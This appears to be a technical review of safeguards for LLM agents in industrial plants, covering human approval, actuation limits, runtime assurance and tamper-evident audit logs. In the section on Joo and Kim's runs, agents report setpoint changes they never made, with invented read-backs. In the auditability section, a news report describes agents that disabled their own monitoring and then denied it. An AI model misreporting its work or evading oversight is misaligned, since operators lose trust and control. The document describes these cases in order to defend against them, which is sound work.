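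*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each used a coding agent on six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

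Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. An approval process that records only the reviewer's confidence would therefore miss most of the failures, but a very short review time might reveal some.

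A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one where the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that a reviewer who has just caught an agent's mistake may relax again after the next good proposal.

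Plant operation differs from programming, but automated checks before human review can lead to the same mistake. An engineer who sees that a proposal has passed a simulation and a panel of AI reviewers may treat those results as proof, just as the programmers treated a passed check.

Yan studied approval decisions directly, using 113 members of the public without software backgrounds, whereas a plant would have trained operators. Participants supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of these seven. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, or 142 seconds on all 18. At that speed, one person could get through a plant's 40 hourly requests in about five minutes, but hardly anyone could check a pressure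 trend in eight seconds.

In a second group, an AI model handled routine actions and referred 10 of the 18 to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants still approved 46% of those seven. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money. Their block rate for the seven actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that exceeded the task.

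Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport and confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. The actions also had no real consequences. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people let an agent go beyond its assigned task than that they would approve a dangerous change to a reactor.

### Evidence from control rooms and from experts

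Studies of plant operation give a more favourable picture of AI advice. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) asked 47 people to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that recommended actions and some without. The system improved performance and reduced workload, but Abbas and colleagues warn that it could make operators less aware of the plant's state and too reliant on its advice. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify abnormal procedures at a nuclear plant. That system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. Neither system was an LLM agent, and good average performance doesn't show what operators do when the advice is wrong.

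Experts may also be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the others paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. A plant operator has a much better reason to check the AI's output, since they may be standing near the equipment.

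According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices become complacent, and complacency is more likely when the automation is highly reliable. Improving an agent could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

The effort needed to correct an error also affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. An approval screen with one button for "yes" and a compulsory form for "no" would push a busy operator towards approving actions that should be rejected.

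### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many requests that they stop examining them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. These are reported incidents, so they don't show how often approval fails overall.

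In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The document also cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that exploit this fatigue, either by wearing down the reviewer with requests or by hiding a harmful action behind a harmless summary. A plant's approval gate should therefore limit how many requests an agent can send to a reviewer, and treat a sudden increase as a possible attack.

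Software should not learn from a tired reviewer's approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. If an engineer clicks "approve" 50 times at the end of a night shift, that does not show that the 51st change is safe to automate.

### What a review request should contain

A prompt that says "Write 84 to TIC-101.SP. Allow?" tells the engineer almost nothing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For the tank, it may be in the earlier steps, the state of the relief valve or what the agent plans to do next. A useful request might look like this:

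| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Raise the tank's setpoint from 80 to 84 °C for two hours; cooling back to 80 °C would take about 30 minutes |
| Evidence | Two separate thermometers read 76 °C one minute ago; the relief valve is in service |
| Alternatives | Leave the setpoint alone, or have a technician inspect the steam supply in 40 minutes |
| Dissent | One of three AI reviewers objected because one thermometer is overdue for calibration |
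| Time left | The contents will become hard to pump in about 50 minutes |
| Consequence of waiting | Lost production but no safety hazard; with no answer, the setpoint stays at 80 °C |

The request should include the dissenting reviewer's objection, because "approved by two of three reviewers" would hide the reason for doubt. The time left to decide should depend on the industrial process, not the agent's schedule. In a replica of a power-grid control room described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, the operations manual allowed 15 minutes to correct an emergency low voltage and 30 minutes to correct an emergency high voltage. Operators with such deadlines know how long they can spend checking.

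*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when they make the AI's answer easy to verify. A link to both temperature trends would therefore be more useful here than a long persuasive explanation, which may do more harm than good. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The screen could show the engineer the tank's readings and ask for a setpoint before showing the agent's proposed 84 °C. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few changes that could cause serious harm.

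A reviewer can also change a proposed action rather than just approve or reject it. The Singapore Consensus document describes a feature of Amazon's agent platform that hands control to a person, who can change the action's parameters or add information before it runs. For example, an engineer might approve 82 °C instead of the proposed 84 °C. The gate should then repeat its checks, because the engineer's number can be wrong too. It should tie the approval to the exact change and take fresh readings before acting, as it should with the votes of AI reviewers.

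### Keeping the ability to run the plant by hand

A person can take over from an agent only if they still know how to do the work. Reid and colleagues argue that people who stop performing a task gradually lose the ability to do it and to judge whether someone else has done it well. They give no measurements for people supervising LLM agents.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how quickly people in simulated air traffic control could step in when the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Participants who had been using less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster. The experiment measured people's immediate readiness to take over, not how much skill they would lose over months or years.

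Plants already have limited capacity to operate manually. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, took this figure from an industry coalition's report. A lack of staff, suitable equipment or skill could explain the low figure.

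When a plant turns off an agent, the PLCs usually keep running, so operators don't have to turn valves by hand. But they may be out of practice at the work the agent did between alarms and control actions, such as working out why a tank is cold. Operators can keep that skill by diagnosing some faults before they see the agent's answer, and by regularly running parts of the process without the agent. A plant should time these exercises. If the crew needs an hour to do what the agent does in five minutes, returning to manual control is not a safe response to a problem that develops in 20 minutes.

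### Is human review indispensable or a formality?

People can recognise situations that nobody wrote into the rules. The engineer who ordered the new chemical that decomposes at 83 °C would refuse a setpoint of 84 °C even if no rule mentions the chemical. People can also use information that never reaches a computer, such as an odd noise from a pump or a contractor's plan to enter the area. Some decisions, like sacrificing a batch to reduce a small risk of injury, need someone who can be held accountable for them, which is one reason that laws require human oversight of some systems.

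This argument shows what a good reviewer could do, but a typical reviewer may not do it. The engineer on duty may not have ordered the chemical, and the request may not mention it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging safety and foreseeing consequences. It argues that having a person in the loop achieves little unless they have an independent view of what the agent is doing. If the agent writes the request, selects the evidence and recommends the answer, the approval may do little more than identify someone to blame.

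Several of these faults have practical remedies. A plant can assign approval to someone who isn't responsible for that shift's output, give reviewers instruments the agent can't influence, and test reviewers with deliberately bad requests that the gate will block even if approved. Feedback from such tests may help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

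A reviewer who misses 40% of harmful changes still stops the other 60%, which is valuable if the remaining safeguards stay as strict as before. The benefit disappears if engineers loosen the automatic limits because "a person checks everything", or if the reviewer approves changes because the automatic checks have passed. Human approval should therefore never override a hard limit. Where the reviewer has no time to think or no independent information, the plant should treat the action as automatic and decide whether it would be acceptable without human review.

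## Bounded actuation: limits on what an agent can change

Whether an action is acceptable without human review depends on how much damage the agent could do if every earlier check failed. Bounded actuation caps that damage. Engineers can set its limits without predicting what a language model will propose, and can keep the same limits when the supplier updates the model.

### The single write path

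The execution gate should be the agent's only way to write to the controller. Joo and Kim built such a gate, which they call a safety layer, for their dry-air test plant. The table uses illustrative limits to show how the safety layer's checks would apply to a chiller, a machine that supplies cold water.

| Check | Illustrative limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted settings | Chilled-water setpoint only | Changes to equipment outside the agent's task |
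| Absolute range | 5–12 °C | Water cold enough to risk freezing, or too warm to cool anything |
| Recent human command | No changes for 30 minutes after an operator's change | The agent undoing an operator's decision |
| Step size | 0.5 °C per command | Sudden jolts to the process |
| Hourly change | 1.5 °C in any 60 minutes | A fast change made of small steps |
| Cumulative change | 1.0 °C from the operator's last setting | Slow drift |
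| Waiting time | 10 minutes between changes | A second change before the first has taken effect |

If a command passes every check, the layer writes the value, reads it back from the controller and records the result. It also records refused commands.

The waiting time between changes has to suit how quickly the process responds. In Joo and Kim's plant, the test chamber's temperature responds with a time constant of about three hours, so after ten minutes an agent would see only about 5% of a change's eventual effect. It might conclude that the change had failed and request another.

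Rate limits also protect the equipment. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) uses them to prevent abrupt torque changes from damaging actuators. The design in *From Detection to Action* checks how fast and how far an actuator would move, and what share of the time it would be working.

The read-back matters because a success message may not mean that the machine carried out the command. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected an LLM agent to a machine that makes X-ray mirrors by depositing layers a few nanometres thick. The machine's interface reported success as soon as the control software accepted a command. If an interlock then blocked the command, the refusal appeared only in the event log. In one case the software accepted a wrongly formatted command and silently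 discarded it, so a power supply stayed off although the interface had reported success.

A lost connection causes a similar problem, because the machine may have carried out a command even if its reply never arrived. Penkov and colleagues' software therefore retries only commands that read data, and the agent has to check the machine's state before sending a change again. It also helps if commands name a target value, such as "set 6.5 °C", because sending "lower by 0.5 °C" twice doubles the change. A read-back only confirms the setpoint stored in the controller, so the layer also needs a measurement of the water temperature.

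### Refusing a request or reducing it

Suppose the chilled-water setpoint is 7.0 °C and the agent requests 4.0 °C. The layer can reject the request or replace it with the nearest value the step limit allows, 6.5 °C.

*LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a paper on radio transmission, takes the second approach. Software replaces negative values from the language model with zero, rescales the rest, smooths sudden changes and keeps the last valid values if the model returns no output. This is reasonable there because a separate calculation keeps the total power within its limit, whatever the model outputs.

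When the layer reduces a request in a plant, it makes a change that nobody proposed. The simulation and the human approval covered the requested 4.0 °C, not the reduced change to 6.5 °C. The agent may also have planned to lower the temperature and raise the water flow together, and reducing only one of these changes could be worse than making neither. Refusal is therefore the better default for setpoints. If the layer does reduce a request, it should repeat the other checks on the new value and tell the agent what it did.

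An agent can respond to a refusal by trying again. This is harmless with a fixed limit, because a value outside the limit will be refused every time. It is dangerous if the check is a statistical test or a learned model that sometimes makes mistakes. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*).

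Their remedy is for the gate to work out the whole set of safe actions before it sees a request. If every action in that set is safe, retrying cannot produce an unsafe one, and the guarantee still holds if the model changes. A list of settings with fixed ranges is a simple version of this, provided every permitted value is safe in the current state. The remaining risk still adds up over time. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million chance that the set contains an unsafe action, and there is one decision every five minutes, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is up to about 10.5%.

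### How small steps add up

Now suppose an engineer left the cumulative limit out of the chiller's write path. The other limits would allow this sequence:

| Time | Request | Result | Setpoint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 4.0 °C | Refused: outside the range and too large a step | 7.0 °C |
| 14:01 | 6.5 °C | Accepted | 6.5 °C |
| 14:11 | 6.0 °C | Accepted | 6.0 °C |
| 14:21 | 5.5 °C | Accepted | 5.5 °C |
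| 14:31 | 5.0 °C | Refused: would make 2.0 °C in one hour | 5.5 °C |
| 15:02 | 5.0 °C | Accepted: the first step is now over an hour old | 5.0 °C |

The layer rejected the original request, but four permitted steps still moved the setpoint two-thirds of the way to the requested value, because the hourly limit controls only how fast the setpoint moves. The cumulative limit of 1.0 °C would have required the agent to ask a person before moving the setpoint past 6.0 °C.

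A cumulative limit works only if the starting point stays fixed. If the layer measured the change from the last accepted value, the starting point would move with every step and the limit would never apply. The hourly limit has a similar weakness if it resets on the hour. The agent could then take three steps between 13:35 and 13:55 and another at 14:05, a change of 2.0 °C in half an hour.

Separate limits also fail to cover settings that affect each other. A chilled-water setpoint of 5.0 °C may be safe at full flow, but if another agent halves the flow, some of the water in the chiller may freeze, even though each change could be within its own limits. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as settings are added. Ten settings with three possible values each have only 30 values to test one at a time, but 59,049 combinations. An engineer can write joint limits for known interactions,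 such as a minimum flow for each temperature, and protect against unknown ones by letting the agent change as few settings as possible.

### Fourteen runs on a real plant

Joo and Kim gave agents control of one setpoint per run on their plant. The agents knew the goal but not which setpoint they could change or what its limits were, so they had to learn both from refusals. Most runs used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and some used the closed model gpt-5.6-sol.

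In the first task, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. It could set the air handler's humidity setpoint from 3% to 7%. In the second task, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any increase from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. It could set the supply-air temperature from 15 to 21 °C, with a cumulative change limit of 3 °C.

| | Dew point | Temperature |
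|---|---|---|
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 | 4 |
| Time from first command (accepted, for dew point) to band | 15–21 minutes | 57–65 minutes |

Both unsuccessful runs began on weekdays, when other researchers' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium temperature. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the band could be reached from that starting point.

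The layer rejected 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint the agent wasn't allowed to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. No setpoint changed during the runs except through the layer.

The 25 refusals show that an agent with a harmless goal will try to use whatever equipment it associates with that goal. They don't mean that the layer prevented 25 accidents. Eleven were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The cumulative limit allowed only about 0.5 °C of warming, so an agent aiming for 0.6 °C would exceed it.

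In these runs, the layer never refused a change because of the absolute range, the waiting time or a recent human command, and no person changed a setting. The results are therefore encouraging for the list of permitted settings and the cumulative limit, but they provide little evidence about how an agent and an operator would share control.

The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had never made. During one temperature run, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. It twice noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant. The layer's own read-back showed the true setting.

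### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Fixed limits stay the same wherever the process is heading, whereas runtime assurance monitors the plant and takes control away from an untrusted controller before the plant becomes unsafe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, as a way to upgrade control software while a plant was running. They describe a factory whose manager turned down a proven improvement because the last change to the PLC code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped. If engineers upgrade one copy out of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new version wins the vote even if it has a bug.

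Simplex has three parts. An advanced but untrusted controller normally runs the process, a monitor checks whether the plant is still in a safe region, and a simple, verified controller takes over if it isn't. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same arrangement for language models and similar systems, and describes it as separating capability from authority. The model can be as capable as its developers can make it, but it controls the equipment only while the monitor's conditions hold. The fallback controller can be much less efficient because it only has to keep the plant safe.

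The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. Suppose a tank must stay below 90 °C, its temperature can rise by at most 0.5 °C per minute, and the fallback needs six minutes to stop the rise. If the monitor checks once a minute, it must switch by 86.5 °C, because the temperature could rise another 3.5 °C during the minute before the next check and the six minutes the fallback needs. A faster fallback would allow a higher switching temperature. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that the untrusted controller can operate only in states from which engineers have proved the fallback can recover.

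Misra and colleagues discuss Black-Box Simplex, a variant that extends the method to controllers whose internal workings are unavailable, as with most commercial language models. But language models are too slow for fast control loops. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) therefore recommends that the model only adjust targets and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while a certified controller runs the fast loop. If the model doesn't respond, the controller keeps using the last target.

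When a gate rejects a new target, keeping the last accepted one is safe only if that target was good. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested this fallback on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, a language model chose purity targets for both products. A gate simulated the next 30 minutes, checked nine constraints and replaced any failed proposal with the last accepted targets.

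In one scenario, the feed flow rose by 20% and the purity began to drift. In 6 of 10 runs without the gate, the agent started adopting the drifting values as its new targets. With the gate, the 95th percentile of the purity error accumulated per run fell from 11.46 to 0.77. But the early steps of the drift had each passed all nine checks, so the last accepted target had already drifted by the time the gate intervened. In one run, the agent eventually tried to return to the original specification, but the gate blocked the change because its simulation predicted a physically impossible negative flow.

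A one-line clarification in the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs of a separate test. Engineers should also check the fallback target or procedure in advance, along with a feasible route to it from wherever the plant may have drifted.

Rosenthal's results also show that a limit can disrupt normal operation if it leaves no margin around the target. In a larger test, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred because the required purity of one product, 99%, was also its upper limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the gate rejected the specification itself at the start of all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

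### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the limit on a process tighter as the process gets closer to danger. Engineers choose a function *h* of the plant's state *x* that is positive when the plant is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. If *u* is the control input, such as a valve opening, and ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, the input must satisfy:

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

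The positive constant α sets how fast the plant may approach the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general form that replaces α*h* with a function of *h*.

For a tank that must not exceed 90 °C, *h* can be 90 − *T*, where *T* is the tank's temperature. The condition then limits the rate of warming to α(90 − *T*). With α = 0.1 per minute, the tank may warm by 1 °C per minute at 80 °C, by 0.4 °C per minute at 86 °C, and not at all at 90 °C. The margin *h* can shrink no faster than exponential decay, so a tank that starts below 90 °C never goes above it.

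A safety filter uses this condition to correct the controller's commands. It selects the permitted input closest to the requested one:

minimise (*u* − *u*_requested)² subject to ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

Suppose each percentage point of steam valve opening adds 0.02 °C per minute and the tank loses 0.4 °C per minute. At 86 °C the controller commands a 60% opening, which would warm the tank by 0.8 °C per minute. The filter reduces the opening to 40%, which gives the permitted 0.4 °C per minute. This causes fewer problems than trimming a setpoint because the filter continuously recalculates the command from the current temperature. It can still cause chattering, where the command switches rapidly between values.

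The method works only if at least one available input satisfies the condition. If a reaction heats the tank faster than it can lose heat, even closing the steam valve won't satisfy it. The filter also needs an accurate model of the plant to predict the valve's effect. If the steam is hotter than modeled and each percentage point of valve opening actually adds 0.03 °C per minute, a 40% opening warms the tank by 0.8 °C per minute, twice the permitted rate. If the controller keeps commanding 60%, the tank will settle at about 91.3 °C, above the limit, even though the filter is working as designed.

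One remedy for errors in the plant model is to require extra safety margin, as in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026). A larger margin tolerates larger errors but blocks more safe commands. *LBA-CBF* (2026) instead compares several plant models with recent measurements and checks commands against those that have predicted well. Its guarantee holds only if the set of models represents the real plant well enough.

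Filters can still help when the model is somewhat wrong. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested one at 4 metres per second with less friction than its models assumed. At 85% of the assumed friction, the system was unsafe in 3 of 16 obstacle layouts without the filter and in none with it. At 70%, it was unsafe in 7 layouts without the filter and in 1 with it.

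### Keeping the safety instrumented system out of reach

The write path, monitor and filter are software that can contain errors, and they often rely on the same sensors as the ordinary controller. The safety instrumented system is there for cases where they fail, so the agent must have no way to change that system's logic, shutdown thresholds or sensors, or to bypass it during maintenance. The agent may read the system's status through a one-way connection.

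This separation is valuable because it makes a single fault less likely to disable both the gate and the safety system. Suppose the gate lets through one dangerous command in 100, and the safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If these failures are independent, both happen for one dangerous command in 100,000. But if a tenth of the gate's failures involve a fault that also disables the safety system, perhaps because an attacker has the password for both, then both fail for about one dangerous command in 1,000, which is a hundred times as often.

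A second copy of the gate's software would not provide the same protection. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital control in nuclear plants shows that the main common-cause concern is software faults, which are present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use a different design, such as a pressure switch wired directly to a shutoff valve, which is crude but does not share the gate's software bugs.

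Penkov and colleagues' machine has a weaker form of this separation. A PLC runs the vacuum system, and the workstation the agent acts through can read its state but can't command it. Other interlocks are in the control software, on the same path that serves the operators' panels, so they block the same commands whether a person or the agent sends them. However, those interlocks would fail if the control software failed. Nobody has tested the arrangement against a deliberate attack.

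An agent still needs its other limits when a safety system is in place. The safety system acts only when a hazard is close, so it may allow the agent to ruin a batch or wear out a pump. Each emergency shutdown is also costly and brings its own risks.

### Where bounds fail

The limits apply only to changes that go through the write path. Wan and colleagues' guarantee explicitly assumes that no other route exists. That is hard to ensure in an old plant, where engineering computers, recipe files and supervisory software may all be able to change the same value. At Joo and Kim's plant, one past incident involved a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents moved physical equipment in Booz Allen's isolated test lab, so a plant cannot rely on an agent's unfamiliarity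 with its equipment. The controller should accept changes only from the gate and from authorised operator stations. Comparing the controller's settings with the gate and station records can reveal changes made by another route.

An inaccurate sensor can make a permitted setpoint dangerous. If a tank's thermometer reads 8 °C low, a setpoint of 84 °C will bring the tank to 92 °C. The setpoint will still be within all its limits, and the screen will show 84 °C.

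Wan and colleagues prove that some sensor problems have no software solution. Suppose two states of a plant require opposite decisions, for example because an increase in heat is safe with a working relief valve and unsafe with a stuck one. Let ᾱ be the largest chance that the gate considers an unsafe action safe, β the chance that it fails to approve the action when it is safe and needed, and δ how well the available information distinguishes the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then:

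ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

If the readings are identical in both states, δ is 0, and a gate with at most a 1% chance of approving the unsafe increase must withhold approval from the safe one at least 99% of the time. If δ is 0.5, it must withhold approval from the safe one at least 49% of the time. A physical test of the relief valve can improve this trade-off, but using a better language model cannot.

Limits can also become outdated, for example when a plant starts using a new chemical that decomposes at 83 °C, below the existing temperature limit. Engineers can tie each range to a product and operating mode, and have the gate block all changes when either is unknown. The plant's formal procedure for approving changes also needs to cover the agent's limits, so that an engineer who orders a new chemical has to review them.

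Harmful combinations of permitted changes are the hardest failure to rule out, because the danger may come from another part of the plant or take hours to appear, as it did when the hydrogen vent lost capacity in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests. Joint limits can block the combinations that engineers have thought of. To reduce the risk from others, a plant can limit how many linked settings change at once and confirm that each change has had its expected effect before allowing the next. This would slow the agent, and it might not be able to help in time if a fault develops quickly.

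## Auditability: records that let others reconstruct a decision

When a hydrogen vent lost capacity in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the plant stopped almost four hours later because of a drum in another part of the process. Anyone investigating such an event has to connect a series of small changes to a much later effect. They need records that software other than the agent made at the time, because they can't rely on the agent's own account. Agents at Joo and Kim's plant reported changes they had never made.

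### What the record must contain

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026), in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, divide the record into the evidence, the path to the decision and the outcome. For a single setpoint change, it should answer five questions. Here is a sample record for a request to warm the tank, in which the engineer approved a smaller change than the agent wanted:

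| Question | Sample values |
|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | Thermometers A and B at 76.1 and 75.9 °C at 14:05:58; relief valve in service; operating manual, revision 7, page 212 |
| What did it propose? | Request 4127 at 14:06:31, from tank-agent-02 on behalf of engineer E-217: raise TIC-101.SP from 80 to 84 °C for two hours |
| Which rules applied? | Rule set 31: relief valve check passed; range of 78–86 °C passed; heating requires human approval |
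| Who or what approved it? | E-217 changed the value to 82 °C and approved it at 14:09:40; the gate repeated its checks on 82 °C, and all passed |
| What did the equipment do? | Gate wrote 82.0 at 14:09:42; controller read back 82.0 at 14:09:43; steam valve opened from 35% to 48%; tank reached 82 °C at 14:51 |

The agent needs its own identity in the record. If it logs in with the engineer's account, its changes will be logged as the engineer's. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the agent's identity and the person who authorised the action as separate required fields. It also recommends creating each entry when the event happens rather than reconstructing the record at the end. The sample record would therefore consist of several entries with the same request number, the last written 45 minutes after the first.

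*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight fields to record similar information, including the agent's software versions and the chain of delegation. The effects field holds the tool's response or the resulting change of state. In a plant, it should also hold later process measurements.

The log should also record refused requests and the rule that blocked each one. A run of refusals may mean that an attacker is looking for a gap in the rules, or that an engineer set a limit too tightly. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, adds a log entry whether its gate accepts an action, rejects it or asks for approval.

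### Append-only logs and hash chains

In an append-only log, software can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. A hash chain makes violations of this rule detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the software calculates the new entry's hash from its content and that previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, content of entry *n*)

The log for the tank might contain these three entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. As in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the first entry uses a fixed word because no entry comes before it.

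| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests 84 °C | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Engineer approves 82 °C | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Controller reads back 82 °C | b904 | 2fa7 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Engineer approves 84 °C". The new content gives a different hash, say e35d. If the forger leaves the old hash, b904, in place, it no longer matches the content. If the forger replaces it with e35d, the new hash doesn't match the previous hash stored in entry 3.

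A forger with full control of the log can recalculate entry 3 as well, and the chain will look valid. The forger could also delete entry 3 undetected because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Anchoring defends against this by giving a second party the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals. If an outside server holds "3 entries, 2fa7", either forgery will conflict with that record.

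Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those to the final entry, because no entry follows it. Committing a combined hash for every 100 entries detected those changes too. Neither method could detect a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of history and shows a different one to each auditor. Comparing the versions with hashes published on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, revealed the fork in all ten trials.

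The interval between anchors determines how much recent history a forger can rewrite. An interval of 100 entries covers less than two minutes at one entry per second, but half an hour at a plant that handles 40 requests an hour and logs five entries for each. Such a plant would do better to anchor after every change, which *AuthGuard-R* suggests for high-risk systems.

### False and missing entries

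A hash chain, like a signature, can reveal later changes to a reading but not whether the reading was accurate when recorded. An attacker who controls the recording computer can also add false entries with valid hashes, although anchors still protect older entries.

The chain also can't reveal an event that never reached it, such as an action that bypassed the recorder, so Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their guarantees. Comparing the log with the controller's own settings can reveal both changes made by another route and a failure of the recorder.

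Log entries can go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports tests in which 9.66% of records disappeared without an error message when two programs wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Sending every entry through a single program, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, avoids simultaneous writes. The recorder should also number events as they arrive, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

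### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October account of agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to that account, one agent then denied having done so. A plant agent told to free disk space could similarly decide that old log files are safe to delete.

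The agent should have no permission to edit, delete or switch off the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps both the log and the authorisation rules away from the computer that runs the agent, which holds no keys. The agent can still submit an explanation, but separate software should write the entry and label the explanation as the agent's claim. The people who maintain the agent shouldn't be able to alter the log either.

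If the gate can't save an entry, for example because the disk is full, it should reject further changes from the agent. The PLCs and the safety instrumented system must keep running so that a logging failure doesn't interrupt control of a reactor.

### Replaying the checks and rerunning the model

An auditor may want to know whether the gate followed its rules or whether the agent would make the same proposal again, and these questions require different tests.

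To replay the checks, the auditor runs the gate's software on the saved request and plant readings, which should produce the same verdict every time. If AI reviewers voted on the request, the replay uses their saved votes, because asking them again might produce different ones. *PACE* (2026), a security design for agents that use tools, also treats saved model outputs as inputs and counts a replay as successful only if every deterministic field matches.

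*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replayed six recorded agent failures, using simulated model calls, and got identical results in 20 repetitions. Recording added 23 microseconds per step. The method can also replace one part of the software with a new version while keeping everything else as recorded. A plant could use this to test whether a revised relief valve rule would have stopped a past incident.

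A replay can produce a different decision if the software uses an input that isn't in the record. For example, a rule that rejects readings more than ten minutes old will reject all of them in a replay a month later if the software reads the current clock instead of the recorded time. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that reports a failure in such cases and identifies the event responsible.

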